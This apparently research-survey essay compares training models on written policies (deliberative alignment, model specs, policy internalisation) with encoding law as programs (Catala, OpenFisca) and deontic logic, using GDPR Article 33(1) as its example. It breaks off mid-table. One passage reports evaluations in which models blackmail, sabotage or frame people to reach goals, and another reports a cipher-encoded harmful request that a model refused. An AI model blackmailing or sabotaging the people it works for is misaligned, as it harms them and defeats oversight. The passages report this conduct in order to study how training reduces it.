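The method suits reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI first trains such a model to be helpful, without any safety data. To make the safety data, it gives a reasoning model a user's request along with the relevant part of its written safety policy, and the model refers to the policy in its chain of thought before answering. A scoring model, also given the policy, rates the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then deletes the policy from the prompts and uses the requests, reasoning and answers for supervised fine-tuning, so that the model learns to cite the policy in its reasoning without having it in the prompt. In the reinforcement learning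 that follows, the scoring model still has the policy and supplies part of the reward.

For the clinic, the prompt would contain Article 33(1) and the question about the laptop. The training target would include reasoning such as this: the clinic is the controller; the records were not encrypted, so a risk is not unlikely and the exception does not apply; the clinic became aware on Monday morning, so the 72 hours end on Thursday morning. The exception was missing from the pharmacy and hotel stories, but it appears in this ordinary case because anyone who applies the article properly has to rule it out. The reasoning also states that the 72 hours start at discovery, so the example no longer fits a rule of "72 hours after the theft", even if the theft and the discovery happened on the same day.

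The prompt contains only the rule and the request, so the model has to work out the verdict, whereas DeepSeek's traces start from a given one. The scoring model can then reject the answer. The answer can still be wrong, because both models read the same text and may misread it in the same way. No human has to label the answers, which OpenAI counts as an advantage.

OpenAI used the method for its o-series models, beginning with o1. In late 2024 it reported that o1 refused harmful requests more reliably than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, that it refused fewer harmless ones, and that the training carried over to unfamiliar kinds of situations. In one sample, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take untraceable payments for a website so that the police cannot find him. The model decodes the request, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses. These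 models are now old, and o1 differed from the others in much more than this training. Anyone who wants to audit the written reasoning also needs to know whether it really produces the answer, which is a separate problem.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

Both companies now publish long documents on how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to do the same, with little independent guidance on how to write such documents.

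OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the version of 29 October 2026, which centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants models to exercise judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision drops much of the detailed guidance on style.

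The Model Spec is far from being a training target. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation" and says it is written mainly for humans. It describes behaviour that OpenAI hopes to reach within about three months, so the models usually lag behind it in some areas. OpenAI also attributes the gap to training, which sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident and cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. OpenAI thinks deliberative alignment helps with this last problem but does not fully solve it. In October, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the new version of the Spec and said it was looking for new ways to make them absorb the principles.

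The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations point the same way. A reader or a model learns little from them about what to do when considerations conflict. The complaint would apply equally well to DeepSeek's Berlin story.

Anthropic still calls its document a constitution, though it has grown beyond the ten principles of 2022. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes in detail the values and conduct that the company intends for its models. Anthropic's training on the document is unusually well documented. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments, mostly on the older Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, that tested models in invented dilemmas where they could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage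 or framing someone for a crime.

They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well, but misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Then they added an instruction to the prompt while the model wrote its answers, such as one to reason openly about rules and norms, and removed it before training. The conduct in the new examples was as good as before, but the answers now explained it, and misconduct fell to about 3 percent.

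Another dataset, unrelated to blackmail, consists of conversations in which users ask for advice on a dilemma of their own, such as a copyright dispute. The model answers, then rewrites its answer with the relevant section of the constitution in the prompt. Training on these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1 percent, compared with 19 percent without the final rewriting step.

This is the best evidence so far that the text adds something to training that good examples alone do not. The benefit may not transfer fully to statutes. Anthropic wrote its constitution partly to explain its reasons, and Kutasov and colleagues think the benefit comes from those reasons. Article 33(1) of the GDPR gives no reasons, but Recital 85 does, listing the harm that an unaddressed breach can do to people, from identity theft to loss of reputation. A trainer using Anthropic's method on the article would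 do well to include the recital in the prompt.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models, before the usual fine-tuning, on many synthetic documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AI systems that act in line with it. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same material written as questions and answers, perhaps because they pick up most of their knowledge from documents in pre-training.

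*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows how such reading can change what a model learns from ambiguous examples. In a toy experiment, two models learn from identical conversations about which cheeses the assistant likes. Beforehand, one model reads documents that attribute these tastes to a preference for affordable things, and the other reads documents that attribute them to a preference for American things. Each model then extends the preference it read about to new subjects. For a rule such as Article 33(1), this suggests that documents about when the time limit starts could steer a model to the right interpretation when its training examples fit two.

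The effect may not last. Kutasov and colleagues found that it survived reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training one model on documents about badly behaved AI changed its behaviour in similar situations, and that the change tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Documents about well-behaved AI did not produce clearly better results in realistic tests. Both findings could be right, because OpenAI used another group's documents and a different model, and it calls its results early. Developers should therefore test for the effect at the end of training rather than halfway through.

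Outsiders can read the specifications, but they mostly can't verify how developers train models on them. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan proposes that developers describe how they get models to follow these documents and report how well the models do so.

### Company policies that leave the prompt

Businesses have a more practical reason to train on a policy. An airline's customer service agent needs the rules on refunds and baggage, and usually gets them in its prompt with every request. Such prompts can reach about 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*. Liu and colleagues, who did the work at Amazon and the University of Illinois, wanted to train the policy into the model and take it out of the prompt. This is called internalisation, and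 they express its goal as

M(q, I, P) ∼ M(q, I, pid).

M is the model, q the user's request, I the general instructions, P the full policy, and pid a short identifier such as "Policy-1356X". The model should respond to the identifier as it would to the full policy. A separate system would choose the right identifier for each request.

Applied literally, the formula also trains the model to reproduce any mistakes it makes when the document is in its prompt. Liu and colleagues avoided this by training on correct solutions. They built CC-Gen, which generates artificial policies along with the databases, requests and right answers for each policy. It can vary the number and size of the tasks, the depth of nested conditions, the size of the databases, and the demands in the request. A condition at depth one is a single "if", while a condition at depth three is an "if" inside an "if" inside another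 "if".

Depth turned out to matter most, even for models that had the policy in front of them. The table gives success rates for policies with five tasks, with 30,000 worked solutions where there was training:

| Tasks completed (%) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, full policy in prompt | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Trained on solutions only | 98 | 59 | 52 |
| Continued pretraining first | 99 | 90 | 85 |
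| Qwen3-32B, full policy in prompt | 82 | 62 | 53 |
| Trained on solutions only | 78 | 42 | 36 |
| Continued pretraining first | 80 | 57 | 47 |

With solutions alone, Qwen2.5-32B's success rate fell from 98 to 52 percent as the conditions deepened. Liu and colleagues call this a fall of up to 46 percent, though it is 46 percentage points.

Their remedy was continued pretraining, which trains the model to predict every word of new material, as in pre-training. This happens before the model is fine-tuned on the solutions. To produce the material, a language model sorts the policy's provisions into factual, behavioural and conditional ones, separates simple conditions from complex ones, and writes text to suit each type. Factual provisions mainly need to be remembered, so it writes paraphrases and questions with answers. For behavioural provisions, it writes demonstrations of good conduct. For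 conditional provisions, it invents scenarios and works through them, for example by taking a passenger and a booking from the database and calculating the baggage fee.

Article 33(1) contains all three types:

| Type | Part of Article 33(1) | Possible training material |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | The limit is 72 hours from awareness | "From what moment does the controller count the 72 hours?", with the answer |
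| Behavioural | A late notification must include reasons | A notification sent on the fifth day that explains the delay |
| Conditional | No duty to notify if a risk is unlikely | A stolen laptop, with and without encryption, and a worked answer for each |

The extra material helped most when there were few solutions to train on, raising Qwen3-32B's success rate by up to 41 points. Under the most deeply nested policies, it raised the rate by up to 22 points. The prompt became up to 97.3 percent shorter. The scenarios contributed only modestly, despite their prominence in the method. At depth three with 30,000 solutions, Qwen3-32B reached 47 percent with them and 44 percent without.

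Qwen3-32B never did as well after training as it had with the policy in its prompt. The weaker Qwen2.5-32B improved greatly, but before training it could hardly use the policy in its prompt. On these tests, training the policy into a model that could already use it from the prompt saved tokens but somewhat reduced accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also tried τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, with only 282 solutions. The model succeeded on 26.96 percent of tasks with the policy in the prompt and 28.70 percent after the full training, when the input was about a third shorter. These percentages match 31 and 33 successes on the 115 tasks in τ-bench's retail section, so the gain is two tasks in a single run.

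### How much of Article 33(1) would survive

A target that includes reasoning from the text can keep much more of the article than a one-word verdict. If the pharmacy discovered its breach twenty hours ago, the answer can be that the pharmacy has not yet missed the 72-hour limit but must still notify without undue delay. For the encrypted laptop, the answer can be that the owner need not report the incident but must document it, provided that the prompt also includes Article 33(5). If the prompt doesn't mention encryption, the target can be a question about it.

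That proviso matters because the training keeps only the text that somebody gave the model. For example, if a payroll firm loses its clients' data, a model given only Article 33(1) could correctly reason from that text that the firm has nothing to do, because the firm is a processor and the paragraph binds controllers. The firm's duty to tell its clients is in Article 33(2).

Even when the prompt contains the right provisions, the model supplies its own meaning for words such as "unlikely". A program can calculate the correct answer to questions under CC-Gen's policies, as it can for baggage fees. But the worked answer for the stolen laptop rests on one model's interpretation, and the scoring model has no firmer basis for its own. The training data includes thousands of such interpretations alongside the wording of the law.

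A model may also lose the ability to state a policy while getting better at applying it. Liu and colleagues asked their trained Qwen3-32B questions about the policy it had learned. After continued pretraining and fine-tuning on 1,000 solutions, it scored 59 out of 100, compared with 76 when it had the document. After 30,000 solutions, it scored 13. Over the same range, its success rate on tasks governed by the policy rose from 16 to 47 percent. Liu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning hard-coded solutions instead of teaching the policy. The model also did poorly when a prompt overrode part of what it had learned.

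A company with a 50,000-token policy might accept that tradeoff. Article 33(1) is only two sentences long, so removing it from the prompt would save very few tokens.

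## Writing law as a program: Catala and OpenFisca

One alternative to training is a formal encoding, a version of the statute in a language with exact semantics that a computer can execute. People who wrote such encodings had trouble with exceptions from the start.

### The British Nationality Act and the logic of exceptions

In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into the logic behind the programming language Prolog. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result. Each rule has the form "A if B and C". Under one rule, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if, at the time of the birth, a parent was a citizen or settled in the country. To find out whether someone is a citizen, the computer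 looks for rules with that conclusion, works back through their conditions, and prompts the user for any missing facts. On request, it shows how it reached its answer.

Section 11(1) makes certain people citizens, and section 11(2) excludes some of them. Sergot and colleagues wrote the exception as a separate rule and added a condition to the first rule that the person is not "prevented by 11.2". Prolog treats this condition as met whenever it fails to prove that the person is prevented. This approach, called negation as failure, is safe only if the program has all the relevant facts.

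The Act treats an abandoned newborn found in the country as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If Prolog's negation handled every "not" in that rule, a baby with unknown parents would not become a citizen, which is the opposite of what the Act intends. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by asking the user directly for some of the negative facts. The conclusion that the baby is a citizen under this rule may also have to be withdrawn if the parents turn up and neither was a citizen or settled, but in ordinary logic a new fact never removes an old conclusion.

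*A Logic for Statutes* (Lawsky, 2018) centers on this feature. Lawsky, a tax law professor, argues that at least some statutory reasoning is defeasible, meaning that further information can defeat a conclusion, and that default logic models it best. In default logic, a general rule applies unless a stated exception does. Legal scholars tend to assume instead that applying a statute is simple deduction once they have settled what its words mean. According to a review in Jotwell, Lawsky divides the tax code into if-then rules and priority rules, which determine which if-then rule prevails, and uses the home mortgage interest deduction as an example.

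The best argument for default logic is the practical one that it keeps the code in the same structure as the statute. Ordinary logic can also handle any finished list of exceptions. For example, "Notify if there is a breach and a risk is not unlikely" has the same effect as the duty and exception in Article 33(1) of the GDPR, and this works well for a provision of two sentences. But tax statutes scatter their exceptions over many pages, and whoever folds them into the general rule has to rewrite it for each one. The rewritten rule then matches no single paragraph that a lawyer could check it against. Sergot and colleagues found that once they had hundreds of rules, whether a small change was easy was "largely a matter of luck".

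### How Catala evaluates a rule

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) built the programming language Catala on Lawsky's idea, with Lawsky's help. A Catala file contains the text of the statute, with each paragraph's code directly after it. A lawyer and a programmer write the code together. Merigoux and colleagues don't expect lawyers to program alone, but want them to be able to read the code and object to it.

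The main example in the Catala paper is section 121 of the US tax code. People who sell their home pay no tax on the profit if they owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The statute then caps the exemption at $250,000, and a later paragraph raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples. In Catala, the higher cap is written as an exception to the lower one and appears in the same place in the file as in the statute.

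Internally, Catala represents such a rule as a default:

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩

Here e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions, j is the condition for the general rule, and c is its consequence. The computer evaluates the exceptions first.

| Exceptions that yield a value | Condition j | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | Not needed | The value of that exception |
| Two or more | Not needed | Conflict, and the program stops |
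| None | True | c |
| None | False | Empty |

For the home sale, j is always true, c is $250,000, and the single exception yields $500,000 if the couple qualifies. An exception can have its own exceptions, so a rule and everything that modifies it form a tree. The programmer sets the order of priority before the program runs. Merigoux and colleagues first let the program work out priorities as it ran, but they dropped that design because it made the language nearly impossible to explain and no statute they had looked at required it.

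A conflict occurs when two exceptions apply and nobody has settled which prevails. The program stops even if both would give the same amount. Merigoux and colleagues see a conflict as either a programmer's mistake or a flaw in the law. Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, mentions such flaws in the US tax code, where some provisions overlap and others leave gaps.

An empty result means no rule covers the case. When an exception gives an empty result, the program moves on to the general rule, but if the final answer is empty, it stops with an error. The drafter has then either left out a provision or found a case the legislature did not address.

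### Article 33(1) as a program

The example below encodes the 72-hour limit and the "unless" clause in simplified Catala-style code. In the 2021 version of Catala, dates consist of a year, month and day, and durations are numbers of days, so hours must be written as a plain whole number.

The file first declares what the rule is about. A scope is roughly what other languages call a function.

```
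declaration enumeration Answer:
  -- HoursLeft content integer
  -- NoNotification

declaration scope Article33:
  context breach_by_controller content boolean
  context feasible_within_72 content boolean
  context risk_unlikely content boolean
  context hours_since_aware content integer
  context answer content Answer
```

*"where feasible, not later than 72 hours after having become aware of it"*

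```
scope Article33:
  definition answer
    under condition breach_by_controller and feasible_within_72
    consequence equals HoursLeft content (72 - hours_since_aware)
```

*"unless the personal data breach is unlikely to result in a risk"*

```
scope Article33:
  exception definition answer
    under condition risk_unlikely
    consequence equals NoNotification
```

Suppose a clinic loses two laptops containing patient records, a week apart. The first has no encryption, while the second has strong encryption, the password is safe, and the clinic has a backup. An asterisk marks the inputs that a person must supply.

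| | First laptop | Second laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Saturday 31 October 2026 | Saturday 7 November 2026 |
| Clinic becomes aware | Monday 2 November, 09:00 | Monday 9 November, 09:00 |
| Clinic runs the program | Tuesday 3 November, 15:00 | Monday 9 November, 17:00 |
| Breach, with the clinic as controller* | Yes | Yes |
| Notification feasible within 72 hours* | Yes | Yes |
| Risk unlikely* | No | Yes |
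| Hours since awareness* | 30 | 8 |
| Answer | 42 hours left, until Thursday at 09:00 | No notification |

For the first laptop, the exception is empty and the general condition is true, so the computer subtracts 30 from 72. For the second, the exception yields a value, so the computer does not do the subtraction. The date of the theft does not affect the result because the code does not refer to it.

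A person supplies all four inputs, and the computer only does one subtraction. The first three inputs take legal or practical judgement, and even the number of hours depends on somebody deciding when the clinic became aware and whether the hour of discovery counts. It also depends on clock changes. If the clinic had become aware at 09:00 on Friday 23 October, its 72 hours would have ended at 08:00 on Monday, because clocks in the EU went back that weekend. The code omits "without undue delay", so a clinic that reads "42 hours left" as permission to wait may break the law.

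The program is more useful for finding omissions. If notification within 72 hours is not feasible for the first laptop, no exception applies, the general condition is false, and the answer is empty, even though the clinic still has to notify without undue delay. A set of training cases with the same gap produces no error message. The drafter might fix the program by adding a second exception, which yields "notify without undue delay" whenever 72 hours is not feasible. But if 72 hours is also not feasible for the encrypted laptop, both exceptions apply and the program reports a conflict. The article clearly requires no notification when a risk is unlikely, so the drafter gives that exception priority.

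### A bug in the French family-benefits software

Merigoux and colleagues also encoded the entire computation of French family benefits, which is defined by 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The program has about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. They compared its results with those of the state's online simulator and found no discrepancy, although the simulator had no option for children in the care of social services.

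They also read the simulator's source code, which was available as part of OpenFisca, and found a bug. Under article L755-12, the income cap on the benefit does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories, but the OpenFisca code applied it. OpenFisca corrected the code after they reported the bug.

Close reading revealed the bug. Comparing the two programs' results had not, presumably because the tests included no overseas family with one child and enough income to reach the cap. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that could help find such cases for Catala programs. It runs a program on actual values, records the conditions that determined which branches the program took, and looks for inputs that would make it take different ones. This can produce test families nobody thought of, but someone still has to determine what the law gives each family.

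Catala's compiler translates Catala code into ordinary programming languages. Merigoux and colleagues used F*, a program for checking proofs, to prove that the translation of defaults preserves their meaning. The proof took one person-month and about 3,500 lines. It does not cover every feature of the language, and the compiler uses a separate version of the translation, not the verified one. Merigoux and colleagues compared the two versions, each about 100 lines long, side by side.

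The proof cannot show that the Catala code matches the statute, so people have to check that by reading the code. Merigoux and colleagues planted a bug in the code for the first paragraph of section 121 by reversing a comparison, then had 18 French law students with no programming experience read it. After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify the code, but only two of the seven had spotted the bug. Merigoux and colleagues find this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, but it also means that five students were prepared to vouch for a wrong program. Lawyers who know American tax law, which these students did not, would probably have done better.

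Comparing encodings with real decisions would be a stronger check. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and finds that they checked results against an administration's own code, a calculator, the encodings themselves, or a single official outcome. None compared encoded rules with independent records of real outcomes under successive versions of the law. So there is good evidence that some encodings agree with other software, but much less evidence that they agree with the law as officials and courts apply it.

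### How OpenFisca represents the law

OpenFisca is free software for modelling taxes and benefits, written in the general-purpose language Python. Each country has its own package of rules. The basic element is the variable, such as a salary or an income tax. Each variable is attached to an entity, such as a person or household, and to a period, such as a month or year. Some variables are inputs, and others have a formula, a Python function that calculates them from other variables.

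OpenFisca keeps rates and thresholds in separate files as parameters. In the sample file in OpenFisca's *Legislation parameters*, the rate in the lowest tax bracket is zero from 1950 and 2 percent from 2010. The formula looks up the rate for a given date, so a new rate usually needs only a new line in the file.

An example in OpenFisca's *Periods and instants* shows how these parts work together. A person earns 100,000 over the three years from 2014 to 2016. OpenFisca spreads the salary evenly over the months and calculates a monthly tax of 388.89 for January 2014 and 416.67 for January 2015, after the rate rises. It calculates zero for January 2017 because nobody entered a salary for that year and the missing value defaults to zero.

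A Catala program stops if it needs an input that nobody supplied, although it gives yes-or-no conclusions a starting value of "false". OpenFisca often starts yes-or-no values as "false", including inputs. OpenFisca's *Variables and formulas* gives the example of a person whose student status is missing, whom the program treats as not a student. This default is convenient for a benefits calculator with hundreds of questions, but for Article 33(1), the result would depend on how the programmer phrased the input. If the variable is "risk unlikely", a clinic that has not assessed the risk has to notify. That fits Recital 85 of the GDPR, under which the controller is expected to demonstrate that a risk is unlikely. If the variable is "risk likely", the same default means the clinic does not have to notify.

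OpenFisca also has no special construct for exceptions. The programmer writes them as further conditions in the formula, in whatever order seems right. If two exceptions overlap, Python follows that order without any warning that the law may not settle which one applies. Catala would not necessarily have prevented the family-benefits bug, since a programmer can overlook an article in any language. But if the team had pasted article L755-12 into a Catala file, a reader could have seen that no code appeared beneath it.

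OpenFisca is nevertheless well established. According to the OpenFisca project, its users include Mes Aides, a French service that calculates people's benefits. PolicyEngine maintains a modified version of OpenFisca to model the British and American tax and benefit systems.

Catala is still at the trial stage in the French administration. *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (Université Paris-Saclay, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Catala team had completed two proofs of concept, one with the national family benefits fund and one with the tax administration, the DGFiP. The DGFiP also has a public repository for encoding income tax in Catala. But according to the *Mlang* entry in the government's software catalogue, code.gouv.fr, M, the administration's much older in-house language, computes French taxpayers' income tax.

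Catala's creators have also helped modernise that older system. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* presents Mlang, a compiler for the existing M code, and reports that the DGFiP was officially moving to it. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* reports that Mlang passed all 476 usable cases in the administration's private tests for 2018. An administration with a working system can gain a good deal from a better compiler without rewriting the law in a new language.

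### What encoding costs

Reported encoding times vary widely. Sadri encoded the British Nationality Act as about 500 rules in two months without legal help, but the program was an experiment and the team tested it only lightly. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to encode about 15 percent of section 121. At that pace the whole section would take just over fifty hours, though they expect the rest to be easier. They also think a small team could encode the entire US tax code in a few years, which is a bold extrapolation from part of one section.

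Much of the time spent writing law as a program goes into working out what the law means. Lawsky teaches section 121 every year, yet Communications of the ACM reports that she and Protzenko debated one fine point for hours.

Merigoux and colleagues answer that somebody has to settle these points anyway. In the French administration they studied, lawyers wrote a specification in ordinary language, and programmers then spent hours on the phone asking what it meant. They also report that after failed attempts to modernise the French military pay system, which involves 174 different bonuses and supplements, some families received a paycheck of three cents. Their answer is convincing for a benefit that millions of households receive, but less so for a company that has one data breach a year. Even if a language model drafted the code quickly, somebody would still have to settle the legal questions.

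### One reading in the code

A program has to give one answer even where the legal text allows several. Section 121 requires two years of ownership, and the program requires 730 days because a regulation defines the year as 365 days. Often the law has no such definition. For example, Protzenko told *Communications of the ACM* that tax law doesn't specify how to round fractions of a cent. Sergot and colleagues had to decide when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen, and chose the day someone finds it, although they thought the Act pointed to the day of birth.

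Legal scholars at COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, object that the people who write the code usually have no authority to settle what the law means. COHUBICOL's *Catala* warns that users may still treat the code as authoritative. It adds that no single document contains all the relevant law, and that the code needs constant upkeep because courts keep changing their interpretations.

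Catala's developers accept much of this. The Catala handbook leaves the decisions to lawyers, and the instructions in the project description on OCaml's *package catala* start with gathering the relevant laws, executive orders and previous cases. The DGFiP's repository has labels for questions that need legal interpretation, questions under research, and readings the administration has validated. The handbook's position is more sensible than the 2021 claim by Merigoux and colleagues that an executable version "obviates the need for an expert legal interpretation" of what the text leaves implicit.

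The labels record who approved a reading, but the reading may still be wrong. The tax administration is a party to every dispute about income tax, and a court may disagree with its reading. Still, a taxpayer's lawyer who objects to "730 days" can point to the line of code that contains it, which is impossible with a trained model.

Leith's criticism is more fundamental. Leith attacked the British Nationality Act program in the 1980s and still argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010) that it rested on a mistaken picture of law as a set of clear rules. Judges interpret legislation in a social context, and translating it into "if" and "then" removes that context. Leith also argues that hardly anyone used the legal expert systems of that period, and that most were little better than checklists.

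Leith's criticism has held up well against the plan to replace lawyers, but it is less fair to Sergot and colleagues, who wrote that they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning and never meant to build a finished system. OpenFisca's use in public services also shows that the approach can work for benefits. Leith's description is accurate for Article 33(1), though, because the program above amounts to three boxes to tick, a number to fill in, and a subtraction.

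### Calculating amounts and regulating conduct

Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala for what they call computational law, where the facts are well defined and officials generally don't need to exercise judgement. The handbook urges caution about automating anything other than taxes and social benefits.

The British Nationality Act was a favourable case for a similar reason. Sergot and colleagues found vague phrases such as "good character" only at the lowest level of detail, beneath many conditions about dates, places and parents. The program could work through those conditions and return a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character". It could also cover official discretion, with an extra rule that applied only if the minister decided that it should. In Article 33(1), the vague words are in the main conditions, so a qualified answer, such as "the clinic need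 not notify if a risk is unlikely", would only repeat the article.

Calculating an amount also differs from regulating what somebody does. In Catala, "42 hours left" is the same kind of value as a family's monthly benefit. If the clinic does nothing and runs the program again 80 hours after becoming aware, the program returns minus 8. Nothing in the code represents that the clinic had a duty, has missed the limit, and must now give reasons with its notification. A programmer could add values and conditions for this, but would have to build the idea of a duty from scratch. *Closing the Loop* (2026) instead extends Catala with operators for obligation, permission and time.

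## Checking compliance with deontic logic

The Catala-style program returned minus 8, but a compliance checker should report a broken duty instead. To do this, it has to represent the clinic's duties separately from what the clinic did.

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that norms differ from other constraints mainly because breaking a norm does not produce an inconsistency. "The clinic must notify" and "the clinic did not notify" can both be true. If the clinic notifies late, it has broken the law, and the law has further rules for what happens next. By contrast, if a database requires a date of birth for every patient, a record without one is an error, and the database rejects it.

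The three basic notions of deontic logic are obligation, prohibition and permission. A person violates an obligation by not doing what it requires, and a prohibition by doing what it forbids. An act is permitted if no obligation or prohibition to the contrary holds. Most of the work concerns obligations, because a prohibition is an obligation not to do something and nobody can violate a permission.

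### Chisholm's paradox

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded modern deontic logic in 1951, and the best-known system that grew out of it is standard deontic logic. McNamara and Prakken explain in *Introduction* that in this system O*p*, or "it ought to be that *p*", means that *p* is true in every ideal world. An ideal world is a possible situation where everything happens as the norms require. The system assumes that at least one ideal world exists, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

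In 1963 Roderick Chisholm described a situation that this system cannot handle:

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours | O*g* |
| It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming | O(*g* → *t*) |
| If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming | ¬*g* → O¬*t* |
| Jones does not go | ¬*g* |

The situation is ordinary, but the formulas contradict each other. In every ideal world, Jones goes, and if he goes he tells his neighbours, so he ought to tell them. But he does not in fact go, so he ought not to tell them.

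The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* shows that the obvious repairs also fail. Writing the third sentence as O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) removes the contradiction, but the sentence then follows from the first one. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any claim about what he does there if he stays at home is trivially true. It would also be true that if Jones does not go, he ought to burn his neighbours' house down. Changing the second sentence to *g* → O*t* makes it follow from the mere fact that Jones stays at home.

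*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) traces the problem to the logic's division of worlds into ideal and non-ideal. Once Jones has stayed at home, nothing he does later can make his world ideal, so the logic cannot rank a world where he at least avoids raising false hopes above one where he doesn't.

Article 33(1) raises a closely related puzzle. In the standard example, Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he does, he ought to kill her gently. Standard deontic logic makes anything that follows from an obligatory act obligatory too. Killing gently entails killing, so once Smith kills his mother, the logic implies that he ought to kill her. Similarly, a clinic that misses the 72-hour limit ought to send a late notification with reasons. Doing so entails notifying late, so the logic implies that the clinic ought to notify late, which contradicts its duty to notify in time.

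Some logicians have made duties depend on time. Until 09:00 on Thursday the clinic ought to notify within the limit, and afterwards it ought to send a late notification with reasons. This works well for Article 33(1), but McNamara and Prakken point out that it does not help with Jones, who can decide to stay at home while there is still time to go, or with Smith, whose two duties apply at the same time. Logicians are still proposing solutions, most recently in *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025).

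### Rules, priorities and chains

A compliance checker needs only a logic that can handle the rules found in statutes and contracts. The Australian computer scientist Guido Governatori and several co-authors developed Defeasible Deontic Logic for such rules. Like the default logic behind Catala, it lets an exception override a general rule, but its conclusions are obligations and permissions. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules, and a superiority relation, which lists which rules prevail over others when they conflict.

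Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, encode part of Australia's consumer credit law like this:

```
r1:                ⇒O  ¬CreditActivity ⊗ 2000CivilPenaltyUnits
r2: CreditLicence  ⇒P  CreditActivity
r2 > r1
```

The conditions are on the left of the arrow, and the letter after the arrow shows whether the rule creates an obligation (O) or a permission (P). Rule r1 has no conditions, so it forbids everyone to engage in credit activities. The symbol ⊗ chains this duty to a second one, which requires anyone who breaks the prohibition to pay a civil penalty of 2,000 units. Rule r2 permits licence holders to engage in credit activities, and the last line gives it priority.

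The duty to pay is a compensatory obligation, because it arises from the breach of another duty. A compensatory obligation is narrower than a rule of the form "if A happens, do B". Governatori illustrates this with an invented privacy act that forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but excuses organisations that destroy the information before looking at it. If the act required everyone who collects information to destroy it, organisations with a court order would have to destroy theirs too.

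Compensating for a breach does not make it permitted. Suppose the act also forbids collecting medical information, except by organisations that may collect personal information. One organisation illegally collects both kinds and destroys only the personal information, unread. Governatori put this case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, who all considered the medical collection illegal. But when he encoded the act in temporal logic, which some other compliance checkers use, the organisation was classified as compliant. His formulas treated an action as permitted if it happens at some point in an acceptable course of events. The collection of personal information therefore counted as permitted once it was compensated for, and so the medical collection did too. He notes that a different encoding in temporal logic might avoid this.

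The verdict can depend on whether the encoder uses a chain. Governatori and colleagues describe a contract that requires payment within seven days, or else payment with 5 percent interest, or else with 10 percent. A customer who eventually pays with 10 percent interest has complied if the encoder puts all three duties in one chain, but has broken two of them if the encoder writes them as separate rules.

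### How the logic proves a duty

To prove that an act is obligatory, the program looks for a rule with that conclusion whose conditions all hold. Then it has to eliminate every attacking rule, meaning every rule with the opposite conclusion. It can discard an attacking rule if one of its conditions fails, or defeat it with a stronger rule that also applies. If the attacking rule is a permission, only a stronger obligation can defeat it.

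To prove a duty later in a chain, the program must also prove that every earlier duty held and was broken. It counts a duty as broken if the facts do not show that it was performed. If the clinic phones the regulator but nobody records the call, the program will find a breach.

Sometimes two rules conflict and neither has priority. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another requires them to enter in an emergency. Without a ranking, the program derives neither duty in an emergency and continues, whereas Catala stops with an error in such a conflict.

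### Article 33(1) and three event logs

A simple encoding of Article 33(1) needs only two rules:

```
a1: breach, controller  ⇒O  notice_within_72h ⊗ late_notice_with_reasons
a2: risk_unlikely       ⇒P  ¬notice_within_72h
a2 > a1
```

It omits "without undue delay" and "where feasible". As before, the 72 hours for the unencrypted laptop ended on Thursday at 09:00. Here are three versions of what the clinic's log might contain:

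| | On time | Late with reasons | Late without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
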